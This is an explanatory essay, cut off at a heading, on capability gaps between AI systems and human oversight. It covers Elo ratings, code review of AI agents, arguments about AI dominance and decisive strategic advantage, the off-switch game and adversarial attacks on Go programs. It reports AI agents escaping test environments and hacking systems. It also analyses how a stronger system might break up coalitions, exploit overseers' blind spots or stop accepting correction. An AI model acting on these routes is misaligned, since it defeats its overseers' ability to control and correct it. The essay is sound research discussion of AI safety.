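# Capability gaps between AI systems, and what AI's lead in programming means for human oversight

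## What do capability, control and oversight mean here?

A capability gap is a difference in skill on a stated task, either between AI systems or between AI systems and the people who supervise them. These gaps matter for safety because supervising work usually requires some ability to tell when it has gone wrong. Researchers ask whether a more capable AI system could keep less capable ones in check. They also ask whether people, or weaker AI systems that people trust, can supervise systems more skilled than themselves. The second question has become practical in programming because AI systems now rank with the best human contestants in programming contests, and developers give these systems work that developers used to do by hand.

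Laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of some AI systems, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that writers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably and without defining either. The term "capability" is also problematic, for different reasons.

### Capability is a profile

An AI system can be far ahead of a person in one skill and behind in another, so it is useful to describe it with a capability profile, which lists what it can do skill by skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure one. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system a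 set of unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and record what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result would be ten percentiles, and a system could be at the 99th in one faculty and below the median in another. Programming is not one of the ten faculties but draws on several of them.

Measured capability profiles are uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives estimates for a set of AI systems on eight dimensions. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition were among the strongest. Action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things persist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems, but the overall level varied. If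 that pattern holds more widely, one number may be a tolerable summary of the gap between two current AI systems, though not of the gap between an AI system and a person, whose strengths may be on different dimensions.

Unevenness can also be hard to see from a system's finished work alone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these profiles "jagged" and describes how a strong skill can cover for a weak one. For example, a system that looks up documents on demand can appear to have a good memory even when its own memory is poor.

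Burnell and colleagues treat capability as a property of the whole system, including its instructions and tools, so the same model may be as capable as its overseer in one setup and much more capable in another. They also note that a profile records what a system can do, not what it tends to do.

Given all this, it is tempting to subtract one number from another anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write down a "capability–control gap":

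G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term on the right stands for the consequential capabilities of an AI system at time t. The second stands for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the system does. The paper calls the subtraction "conceptual notation" because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not create one. Better monitoring in one place could also raise the total control score while a critical permission elsewhere stayed unguarded. Even the direction of change says little about safety, since a widening gap may remain within a safe margin and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The paper recommends keeping separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, which seems right. The equation is then useful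 mainly as a reminder to compare capability with control.

### A gap that one number can express

On a single task with clear winners and losers, one number does work. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the standard version for chess. Each player has a rating, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. If d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, then

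P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player wins 1/1.316, or about 76% of games. A lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, about 91%. A lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (In chess, where a draw counts as half a win, the formula strictly gives an expected score.)

The 400 is a convention. The course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) trace it to the US Chess Federation, which already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players. Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to win about three games in four, and 400, twice the class width, was a round number that came close to producing that result.

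Programming contests use related rating systems, and some researchers have applied the Elo formula to games between an overseer and the system it supervises. The formula has three limits. Ratings compare players only within the pool in which they were calculated, so a rating from one contest site does not convert into a rating from another. Statistical tests on chess results suggest that weaker players win somewhat more often than Elo's model predicts, so its figures for very large leads are the least reliable. Finally, the formula gives an average over many games. An overseer that wins 99 games in 100 still loses one, and its rating does not reflect how much harm that loss does.

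### Dominance, control and oversight

Being able to beat someone is different from being able to direct them. Biologists call the first dominance. *Modeling Social Dominance* (Newton-Fisher, 2017), which applies Elo ratings to animals, describes dominance as a property of a pair, in which the animal that persistently wins their conflicts is dominant to the other. For AI, dominance means a consistent advantage when two parties compete, and it applies only to what they compete at. A modern chess program beats every human player but has no power over any of them away from the board.

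Control is the ability to decide what another system does, to limit it and to stop it. Manheim and Homewood borrow a definition from the study of company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". For AI systems, the definition should add "even if the system resists", because a stop button that works only on a cooperative system is not a reliable safeguard. A person who controls the passwords and the power supply can stop a program that writes better code than they do, as long as those limits hold. Sienicki and Sienicki note that cognitive ability does not by itself confer physical, economic, institutional or political power. The same model poses different risks in an isolated test environment and in a product with tools, users and permissions.

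*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. More generally, oversight means understanding what a system does well enough to judge it, and having the power to correct it. The paper also distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved. A company may have qualified reviewers and good monitoring tools but still skip the reviews because they take time and money.

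Because oversight in this sense includes some control, people understandably conflate the two. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adopts a definition from the International AI Safety Report that explicitly combines them, with control as the ability to exercise oversight and to adjust or halt unwanted behaviour. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the terms mainly by timing. Control operates before or during a system's use and prevents failures, while oversight works afterwards, or at the level of policy, and finds and repairs them. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control. That distinction suits a regulator who wants companies to document their safeguards. For questions about skill, it is more useful to ask whether the overseer understands the system. An operator who confines a system to a sealed environment without understanding anything it does has control without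 oversight. A chess arbiter can oversee a game between two players who would both easily beat the arbiter, because applying the rules takes less skill than winning. Much of the hope for supervising stronger AI systems depends on finding tasks that likewise take less skill to oversee than to perform.

### What an overseer needs

Legal and psychological research has tried to define when human oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four necessary conditions: the overseer must have the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only observe does not meet the first condition, and neither does someone whose stop button is broken. Someone whose job is so uneventful that their attention inevitably drifts does not meet the self-control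 condition.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn these conditions into a working framework built around two activities, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it and the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds when an action that would address the risk is feasible and the overseer is able to take it. The second part depends on:

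- authority, which includes the necessary access and permissions;
- expertise in the domain, enough to carry out the intervention;
- willingness to step in, which varies with the person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility;
- awareness of the situation, which comes from the monitoring;
- coordination, where several people share the job.

A capability gap most directly affects an overseer's expertise and awareness, and can leave their authority unchanged. An overseer may keep every formal power to stop a system but lose the ability to tell when to use it, and an organisation chart would not show that loss. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in poorly designed arrangements, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

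*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) has a shorter list of requirements for overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agent's authority must have limits, checkpoints must be placed according to risk, and the overseer must have an independent basis for judgment and the power to stop the agent. A person "in the loop" who sees the wrong evidence, or sees it only after the consequential change, does not meet these requirements. The independent basis is the hard requirement to meet under a capability gap, because an overseer who cannot follow the work must rely on someone else's account of it, and the most convenient account often comes from the system itself.

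### Strong over weak, weak over strong

Supervision across a gap can run in either direction, and different conditions come under strain in each.

When a stronger system supervises a weaker one, the supervisor's expertise is less of a concern than its intentions, its authority, and its ability to keep up with many weaker systems at once. A mediocre reviewer who wants the right outcome is better than an expert who doesn't, because the expert's approval is harder to question.

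People who supervise a stronger system usually have the authority to do so and, one hopes, suitable intentions, but their understanding is in doubt. Researchers call methods for this case scalable oversight, though the phrase has changed in meaning. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for making good use of limited human supervision in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The first problem is a shortage of time and the second a shortage of ability, and a team can have either one without the other. The same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

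An answer for one direction therefore does not carry over to the other. Even if a strong AI system could reliably supervise weaker ones, people would still have to decide whether to trust the strong one. That is the weak-over-strong problem again, with more depending on it. And even if people could not judge a stronger system's work, the system would not necessarily be able to control them or other AI systems, because control also requires access and permissions that skill alone does not provide.

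### Why programming is the skill at issue

A lead in programming, unlike a lead in chess, applies to AI systems themselves. AI systems are software, and engineers use other software to build and train them. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, which combined language models with automated testing and improved components used in AI training. AI systems also act through code. A language model produces text, which affects a database or a website only when a surrounding program executes what the model proposes. The tools that overseers depend on, such as logs, alerts and dashboards, are programs too. A party with much greater programming skill therefore has an advantage in making AI systems, in acting through them, and in understanding or altering the tools used to monitor them.

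Code is also hard to supervise by watching it being written. Manheim and Homewood observe that people can test an AI system's changes to a complex program, or formally prove some properties of them, but that following the changes in real time is of little use because even the program's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Long before AI, programmers dealt with this problem among themselves by holding changes for approval before accepting them. A team keeps an agreed main version of its code. Someone who wants to change it edits a separate copy and submits a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines added and removed, usually with an explanation, and asks the team to merge them into the main version. In code review, someone or something other than the author reads and tests the proposal, then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it.

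Code review is one of several ways developers oversee an AI agent that writes code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of work: setting instructions and limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching and interrupting it as it runs, and checking the output afterwards. Code review belongs to the last group, but it still happens before the change takes effect if the team enforces its review requirement.

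In principle, a pull request meets all four requirements in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. Only certain people can merge, review comes before the change takes effect, the reviewer can read the code directly, and rejected code never enters the main version. The reviewer's skill matters most for the third requirement, reading the code independently. A reviewer who cannot follow the code must rely on the author's explanation and the test results, and the author may have written the tests too.

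## Does greater capability let one system dominate another?

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon overtake human abilities and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on the control of AI, quotes the passage in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell suggests that Turing reasoned as follows. Human power over the world comes from intelligence, so machines more intelligent than humans would have more power, and people would have to keep power over them forever.

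Most writers make this argument about AI systems and people. If it is sound, it should also hold between AI systems, and a strong system could dominate weaker ones even if no one had put it in charge.

### The argument and its premises

Russell's best-known version of this argument is the gorilla problem, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell asks whether people can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, and adds that people have one advantage: they make the first move. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans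 in virtually every domain of interest. He argues that the first one might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in a 2023 interview that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*).

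Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, is more cautious about the final step. In the chapter on control in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he points out that modern people know far more than Stone Age people did, yet one modern person sent back with only that knowledge probably could not take over their world. He thinks the outcome with AI also depends on factors such as how fast AI develops, how well people understand the systems, how people deploy them, and whether governments and companies coordinate.

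Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. People dominate other animals because people are more intelligent.
2. The same relation will hold between AI systems and people once the gap is large, because a less capable party can rarely control a much more capable one.
3. A system can turn greater capability into power, meaning resources, permissions and influence over events.
4. At some point one system, or a group of systems acting together, will have such a lead that everyone else combined cannot stop it.
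5. It will use that lead for ends that the weaker parties would reject.

Without the last of these, the argument shows only that a system could dominate others. All five are open to dispute.

### Intelligence or culture?

Campanella (2024) gives the usual reading of the gorilla story, that humans came to effectively dominate the world because they developed much bigger brains. But according to Transpolitica, people control physically stronger animals through technology such as spears and enclosures, strength of numbers, and cunning. Of these, only cunning belongs to an individual mind, and an unarmed person alone with a gorilla does not dominate it.

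Some experimental evidence shows how far individual intelligence accounts for the difference. Herrmann and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), gave the same tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues from this and other evidence that human success comes mainly from knowledge that groups build up over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died of hunger and exhaustion in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers did not know how to prepare the local food safely, though they were no less intelligent than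 the Yandruwandha.

Comparing apes with two-year-olds favors the apes, since the children go on to become adults. Human minds can also accumulate culture, which ape minds mostly cannot do. Most plausibly, some difference in intelligence made culture possible, and culture and population size then very slowly produced human dominance. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and were scarce for most of that time.

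This weakens the first premise but offers little reassurance about AI. Language models learn from the written record of human culture, so they start with a large share of what people took millennia to work out. They can also be numerous, since many copies of a model can run on different hardware. Hinton, in a talk reported by MIT Sloan, points this out and adds that whatever one copy learns the others can know too, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. If culture and numbers made humans dominant, an AI system could have both advantages.

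An AI system with a million copies, a shared memory and access to other people's software might well dominate a more intelligent one that runs as a single copy, with no tools and no memory between sessions. The single copy resembles Ngo's stranded time traveller, while the system with a million copies is closer to the position of humans among apes.

### Do the less capable ever control the more capable?

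Hinton's remark is a generalisation from cases, and he has put it in stronger and weaker forms. Leslie, who doubts that people in this debate use the word "intelligence" carefully, quotes him as knowing of no examples. By 2025 he had one, and Fortune (2025) reports him saying that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have".

A baby influences its mother but does not control her in the sense that matters for safety, because it could not stop her if she resisted. Hinton more or less concedes this. In ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report on his talk at a science festival in Tenerife, he explains that crying works because the mother's instincts push her to respond. He wants developers to give a superintelligence an equally deep concern for people, one it would not want to remove even if it could rewrite its own code. He says a mother may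 wish she could sleep through the crying, but she would not wish to lose the instinct. His proposal concerns the AI system's goals and would still leave the system in charge, as the mother is.

There are better examples of a less capable party controlling a more capable one. Prison guards hold prisoners who are cleverer than they are, using walls, keys, shifts and colleagues. Shareholders without medical training own hospitals. A defender of Hinton can fairly answer that these gaps are small, since all the parties are human and can follow one another's plans once they are explained. Hinton described a larger gap in his Tenerife talks, where he suggested that machines may understand things human brains never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. Nobody has an example of the weaker side controlling the stronger across a gap that large. But the only cases of such a gap are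 between species, and in those cases the weaker side did not build the stronger one or set its starting conditions.

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, calls states and large companies the best analogues we have for highly capable AI. They combine the skills of many people, achieve things no individual could, and can do enormous damage, for example by starting a war. People still guide them, imperfectly but mostly to human benefit. Bowkis thinks this contradicts Hinton, but adds that individuals have guided them only by getting another entity of similar power to apply pressure, as when one state imposes sanctions on another or the European Union legislates against social media companies.

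The standard answer is that these organisations are made of people. A ministry can work only as fast as its staff can think, and they can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. They also need food, safety and a habitable planet, like everyone else, which somewhat limits what they will do together. An AI system running as many copies has none of these limits unless someone builds them in. Companies also tend to exceed individual people more in the volume and range of their work than in its depth. A car maker can build what no engineer could build alone, but on one hard problem it is usually about as good as its best engineer.

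Not everyone agrees that people control companies. Russell cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares uncontrollable AI systems to fossil-fuel corporations that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. On balance, the comparison with organisations seems to show that people can partly control something more capable than themselves, provided power is spread among several such things and their parts can object.

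### Employers and experts

Economists study a version of this called the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer or a patient, relies on an agent, such as an employee or a surgeon, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal cannot fully see. Agents often know far more than their principals, which usually leads to some waste and occasional scandals, but the principal stays in charge. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used this point to dispute concerns about AI risk, arguing that the economics of agency gives no general reason to expect losses to explode as agents become smarter.

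A textbook model shows what the losses do depend on. Suppose the agent's honest work succeeds with probability p, and shirking still produces an apparent success with probability q. Effort costs the agent c. The principal sees only success or failure, and pays w for a success and nothing for a failure. Honest work is worth the agent's while if

p·w − c ≥ q·w, which means w ≥ c / (p − q)

At the lowest wage that works, the agent earns this much more than the effort cost, on average:

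q·c / (p − q)

Suppose honest work has an effort cost of 10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If shirking looks like success 20% of the time, the wage for success must be about 17, which leaves the agent a surplus of about 3. If shirking looks like success 70% of the time, the wage must be 100 and the surplus is 70. The required wage grows without limit as that rate approaches 80%, and at 80% no wage is enough.

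Intelligence does not appear in these formulas, which supports Hanson. A brilliant surgeon is no harder to employ than a mediocre one when the employer can see whether patients recover. But an agent can use its intelligence to raise q by producing bad work that passes for good, and then the cost has no upper limit. The reply is therefore strong for tasks whose results a less skilled principal can check, and weak for other tasks.

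The model also assumes that the agent wants the wage and cannot take it by other means. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson found that models in this literature rarely deal with an agent much more intelligent than its principal, and generally assume that someone enforces the contract. Hanson's evidence comes from a world with courts and professional bodies, staffed by people about as able as the agents they discipline.

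AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a case where that support is missing, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company, and many adults apply to run it for him. Interviews, trial periods and references do not help much, because a dishonest applicant who is capable enough will do well in all of them. The child has the legal authority of a principal but cannot tell which candidates are honest.

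Russell thinks the comparison with employment fails for a more hopeful reason. Unlike a human employee, a machine need not have interests of its own, and its makers can design it to serve the other party. But current methods may not produce such machines. In his 2024 talk, Russell says that training a language model to imitate people is likely to give it human goals, which it would then pursue for itself.

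### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the argument's step from skill to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They note that people today differ little in biology from prehistoric people but have vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools, which now include AI. They conclude that safety work should focus on limiting the power AI systems get, however capable the systems are. They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable.

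This distinction exposes a gap in some versions of the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of Bostrom's reasoning hosted by KIT, a German university, includes the premise, called "Superpower", that an early superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring all resources on Earth, including people, under its control. The cognitive means might follow from the definition of superintelligence, but the physical means do not, so the argument needs a separate account of how the system would get them.

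AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, describes two ways a system could gain control over decisions. People could hand over power in most fields because AI systems make better decisions, just as they might give up driving if cars came to drive themselves better. Or a system could manipulate the situation to gain control over decisions that nobody assigned to it. The group also lists the counterargument that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks, which makes many "decisions" for them and does not seem to have disempowered them. For example, a route planner can find routes better than any driver, but it has no influence over where the driver wants to go.

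That counterargument is strong for software that does one thing when someone asks. It is weaker for systems that act on their own over many steps, and there is now some evidence against it. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that AI agents hacked into other systems that nobody had given them access to. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the agents had first escaped their test environments. Hinton had predicted in 2023 that a system that knows how to program would find ways around the restrictions people put on it.

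Capability and power remain distinct despite such incidents. The agents gained access to particular computers, which is far from controlling the companies that owned them. But the limits that keep a capable system from gaining power are only as strong as whatever enforces them, and when software enforces them, a system needs programming skill to get around them. A system that can only write excellent code might therefore gain considerable digital power, but very little of any other kind without help from people.

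### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, which the book defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Participants tested the idea against history.

One proposed example is the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, took rulers hostage, and fought alongside large numbers of local rebels who expected to benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, answered that an AI system could have the same kind of help. A takeover could look like a war between human factions rather than robots against humans, with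 an AI system advising one side and somehow ending up in charge itself. This seems right, but it also means that the example is poor evidence about technology or intelligence alone, because the conquests depended on existing divisions.

The other example was the brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, says that human considerations kept the United States from using its advantage to create a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with only one effective decision-maker at the top. He adds that an AI system might have fewer such scruples. One of Grace's participants doubted that the advantage was decisive. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, the participant argued, so if the few bombs then available had destroyed several of its cities,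 it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have created a singleton, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require far more than the power to threaten destruction, perhaps safety from every existing and future attack. The same technology could be decisive in one century and inadequate in another. A system could cause a catastrophe with much less power than domination requires, for instance through an attack that destroyed the system along with its victims.

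By one estimate, a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. It would produce $10 trillion, when the world economy was producing about $80 trillion a year. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano also thought that a firm that became dominant by economic means would be more likely to lose its assets to a government than to seize anyone else's.

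For Christiano, whether one system could dominate depends on how fast capability changes. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise. This could happen if the value of different resources shifted abruptly, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources suddenly held 90% of what mattered. Slower change gives rivals time to copy, prepare or intervene.

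*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, lists several more practical questions for testing a specific path to domination: whether it needs speculative technology, what materials it needs, how long someone would need to control the AI, and what others could do in reply. Nuclear weapons, for example, require uranium or plutonium, while an attack on computers requires only a computer. A greater lead in intelligence shortens some steps along a path, but others, such as refining uranium, still take about as long as before.

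### Would the stronger system use its lead?

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to misuse its lead because he considers intelligence and goals to be separate. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a highly intelligent system won't necessarily share human values. Many different goals also give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because it needs resources and must keep running to achieve them.

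Russell's answer is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He and colleagues proved the underlying result in a model called the off-switch game, and an example shows how it works. Suppose a machine is considering an action that, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person it serves. If it acts, the expected value is 2. If it waits and the person knows the action's true value, the person will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10, or 5. A machine whose only goal is to serve the person's interests therefore does better by letting the person control the off switch.

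The capability gap comes in through the phrase "and the person knows". Suppose the person judges wrongly with probability e. Waiting is then worth

½ × (1 − e) × 10 + ½ × e × (−6) = 5 − 8e

This exceeds 2 only while e is below 37.5%. A machine that trusts its own judgment more than the person's, perhaps correctly, has less reason to defer, and a wider gap in skill weakens that reason further. So even a well-meaning system might stop accepting correction if it thought its overseer was bad enough at the job. Developers could instead train a system to accept correction regardless, but that is a different goal from serving someone's interests as well as possible.

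### What can offset a gap in skill

Several things can stop a large gap in skill from deciding the outcome. The simplest is saturation, a ceiling on how well anyone can do. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a child can memorise the right replies, so even a far more intelligent opponent cannot beat that child. But the ceiling has to be within the weaker side's reach. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, but people cannot play it perfectly, so a perfect program still beats them.

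Outside games, the clearest case is a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that even the cleverest attacker can learn only the message's length from the coded text. But saturation protects the weaker side only as long as the contest stays within its rules, and an opponent can try to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

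A handicap in resources works differently. Chess has a long tradition of giving "odds", in which the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1. On equal terms he would have been lucky to draw one game. The missing knight, a thirteenth of a side's starting material by the usual count, excluding the king, outweighed a gap in skill that no human player could make up.

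Later programs have shifted that boundary. Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, has versions trained specially for odds games. They avoid exchanging pieces and steer towards positions in which people make mistakes, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast online games after starting without a knight. Starting without a queen is a much larger handicap. The odds versions can still beat many club players that way, especially in fast games, but a master with time to think should win. A handicap therefore matters less as the skill gap grows, and skill at exploiting human error offsets it faster than general strength does. People who set up an AI system can also handicap it by limiting what it starts with. But a chess program can regain a queen only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board, whereas a system in the world may find more ways to acquire what its makers withheld.

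### A hidden weakness

Research on the board game Go suggests that a weakness can offset even a large lead in capability. In written evidence to the US Senate, Russell (2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) described his group's work on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. By Elo's formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead should lose about one game in 300. Yet Russell reported that an average player could beat these programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble.

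In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go in general, and an amateur could beat an early version of it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Pelrine is a strong amateur, so Russell's "average human player" slightly understates his skill, but he is far weaker than the professionals KataGo would easily beat.

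Attempts to repair the weakness have had little success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first trained the program on examples of the losing positions, the second repeatedly attacked and retrained it, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers overcame all three, winning between about 78% and 91% of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

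These results are good evidence that a high average level of play can hide a severe and lasting weakness, even in a narrow game that rewards robustness. They give less reason to think that people could control a stronger system this way. The researchers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and consult its internal workings, and KataGo did not adapt during the attack or hide anything. Someone facing a stronger system outside an experiment might get only one attempt. The stronger system can also look for weaknesses in its overseers, and its chance of succeeding at least once grows if it can try many times. Hinton says in Egan's report that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. A guard who stops 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred independent ones in a row.

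### Prediction and coalitions

Plans fail when the world is hard to predict, and greater intelligence helps less with prediction than one might expect. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly about human affairs and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

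An elaborate plot to take over the world would run into this limit on prediction at every step. But a capable system doesn't need to predict everything. It can act, see what happens and adjust, and a faster system can do that more often. Overseers face the same limit and may be unable to predict what the system will do.

Weaker parties can also combine. Coalitions are behind most of Bowkis's examples of control over states, and they explain how people came to hold elephants. How much a coalition gains from more members depends on the task. Numbers count directly in a siege, an election or a boycott, but adding people to a chess team improves its best idea slowly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who had advice from strong young players and chose each move by vote, though he found the game unusually difficult.

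A stronger party can also stop a coalition from forming. The Spanish, for example, recruited the enemies of the people they were fighting. A participant in Grace's discussion suggested that an AI system might likewise promote "anti-coordination", as the Italian mafia did when it broke up cooperation within the police. Weaker AI systems make it harder to count who would be on each side, since they might side with people, with the stronger system or with nobody.

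### Which offsets last as the gap grows

If the weaker party can already perform a task as well as possible, a stronger system has no advantage at that task, however large the capability gap. A safeguard that truly works at that limit is no easier for the stronger system to break. Such safeguards usually fail because they cover less than their designers thought. Greater capability also does little to overcome limits on prediction, because each further step of foresight multiplies the resources required.

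A handicap matters less as the capability gap grows, as the chess results show, but a large enough handicap could still be decisive after any realistic improvement. No player with only a king can beat a competent opponent who has a full set of pieces. It is harder to predict whether greater capability would remove hidden weaknesses. KataGo's weakness has persisted despite the program's great strength and deliberate attempts to fix it, which suggests that more capability of the same kind does not remove such faults. A system able to study its own failures might do better, but its overseers would not necessarily know when it had succeeded.

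Coalitions probably shrink fastest where the stronger side is better at persuasion or planning, and slowest where the coalition controls something physical, such as the power supply. A coalition also has to agree quickly enough to respond, so a thousand people who need a month to decide can't compete with an opponent that needs a day.

### When the argument goes through

The argument from capability to dominance is at its strongest when most of the following hold:

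- The stronger system's lead covers the skills that the conflict turns on. A profile with one towering skill is enough only if that skill can obtain the others, or buy them.
- The outcome has no ceiling that the weaker side can reach, or the stronger system can move to a different contest that has none.
- It already has substantial resources and permissions, or can get them faster than others can take them away.
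- The gap opens quickly, before rivals and institutions adapt.
- The weaker parties cannot act together, or do not realise in time that they need to.
- They cannot find and use the stronger system's blind spots before it exploits theirs.
- The system's goals conflict with theirs, and it is able to produce bad work that passes for good.

The gorillas met nearly all of these conditions. The change was slow, but that did not help them because they had no means of adapting. People today meet fewer of the conditions in relation to current AI systems, mainly because people still own the hardware, grant the permissions and can act together. Two AI systems in the same data centre own nothing, so the outcome between them depends largely on which one holds the passwords and whether the other is skilled enough to break the software that protects them.

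## Could a stronger AI system keep weaker ones under control?

Some writers have proposed guardians, AI systems that keep other AI systems in check, mostly because they expect people to be too slow for the job. But a guardian would need the passwords and permissions for every system it oversees, and it would not automatically get them by being more intelligent.

### Singletons and nannies

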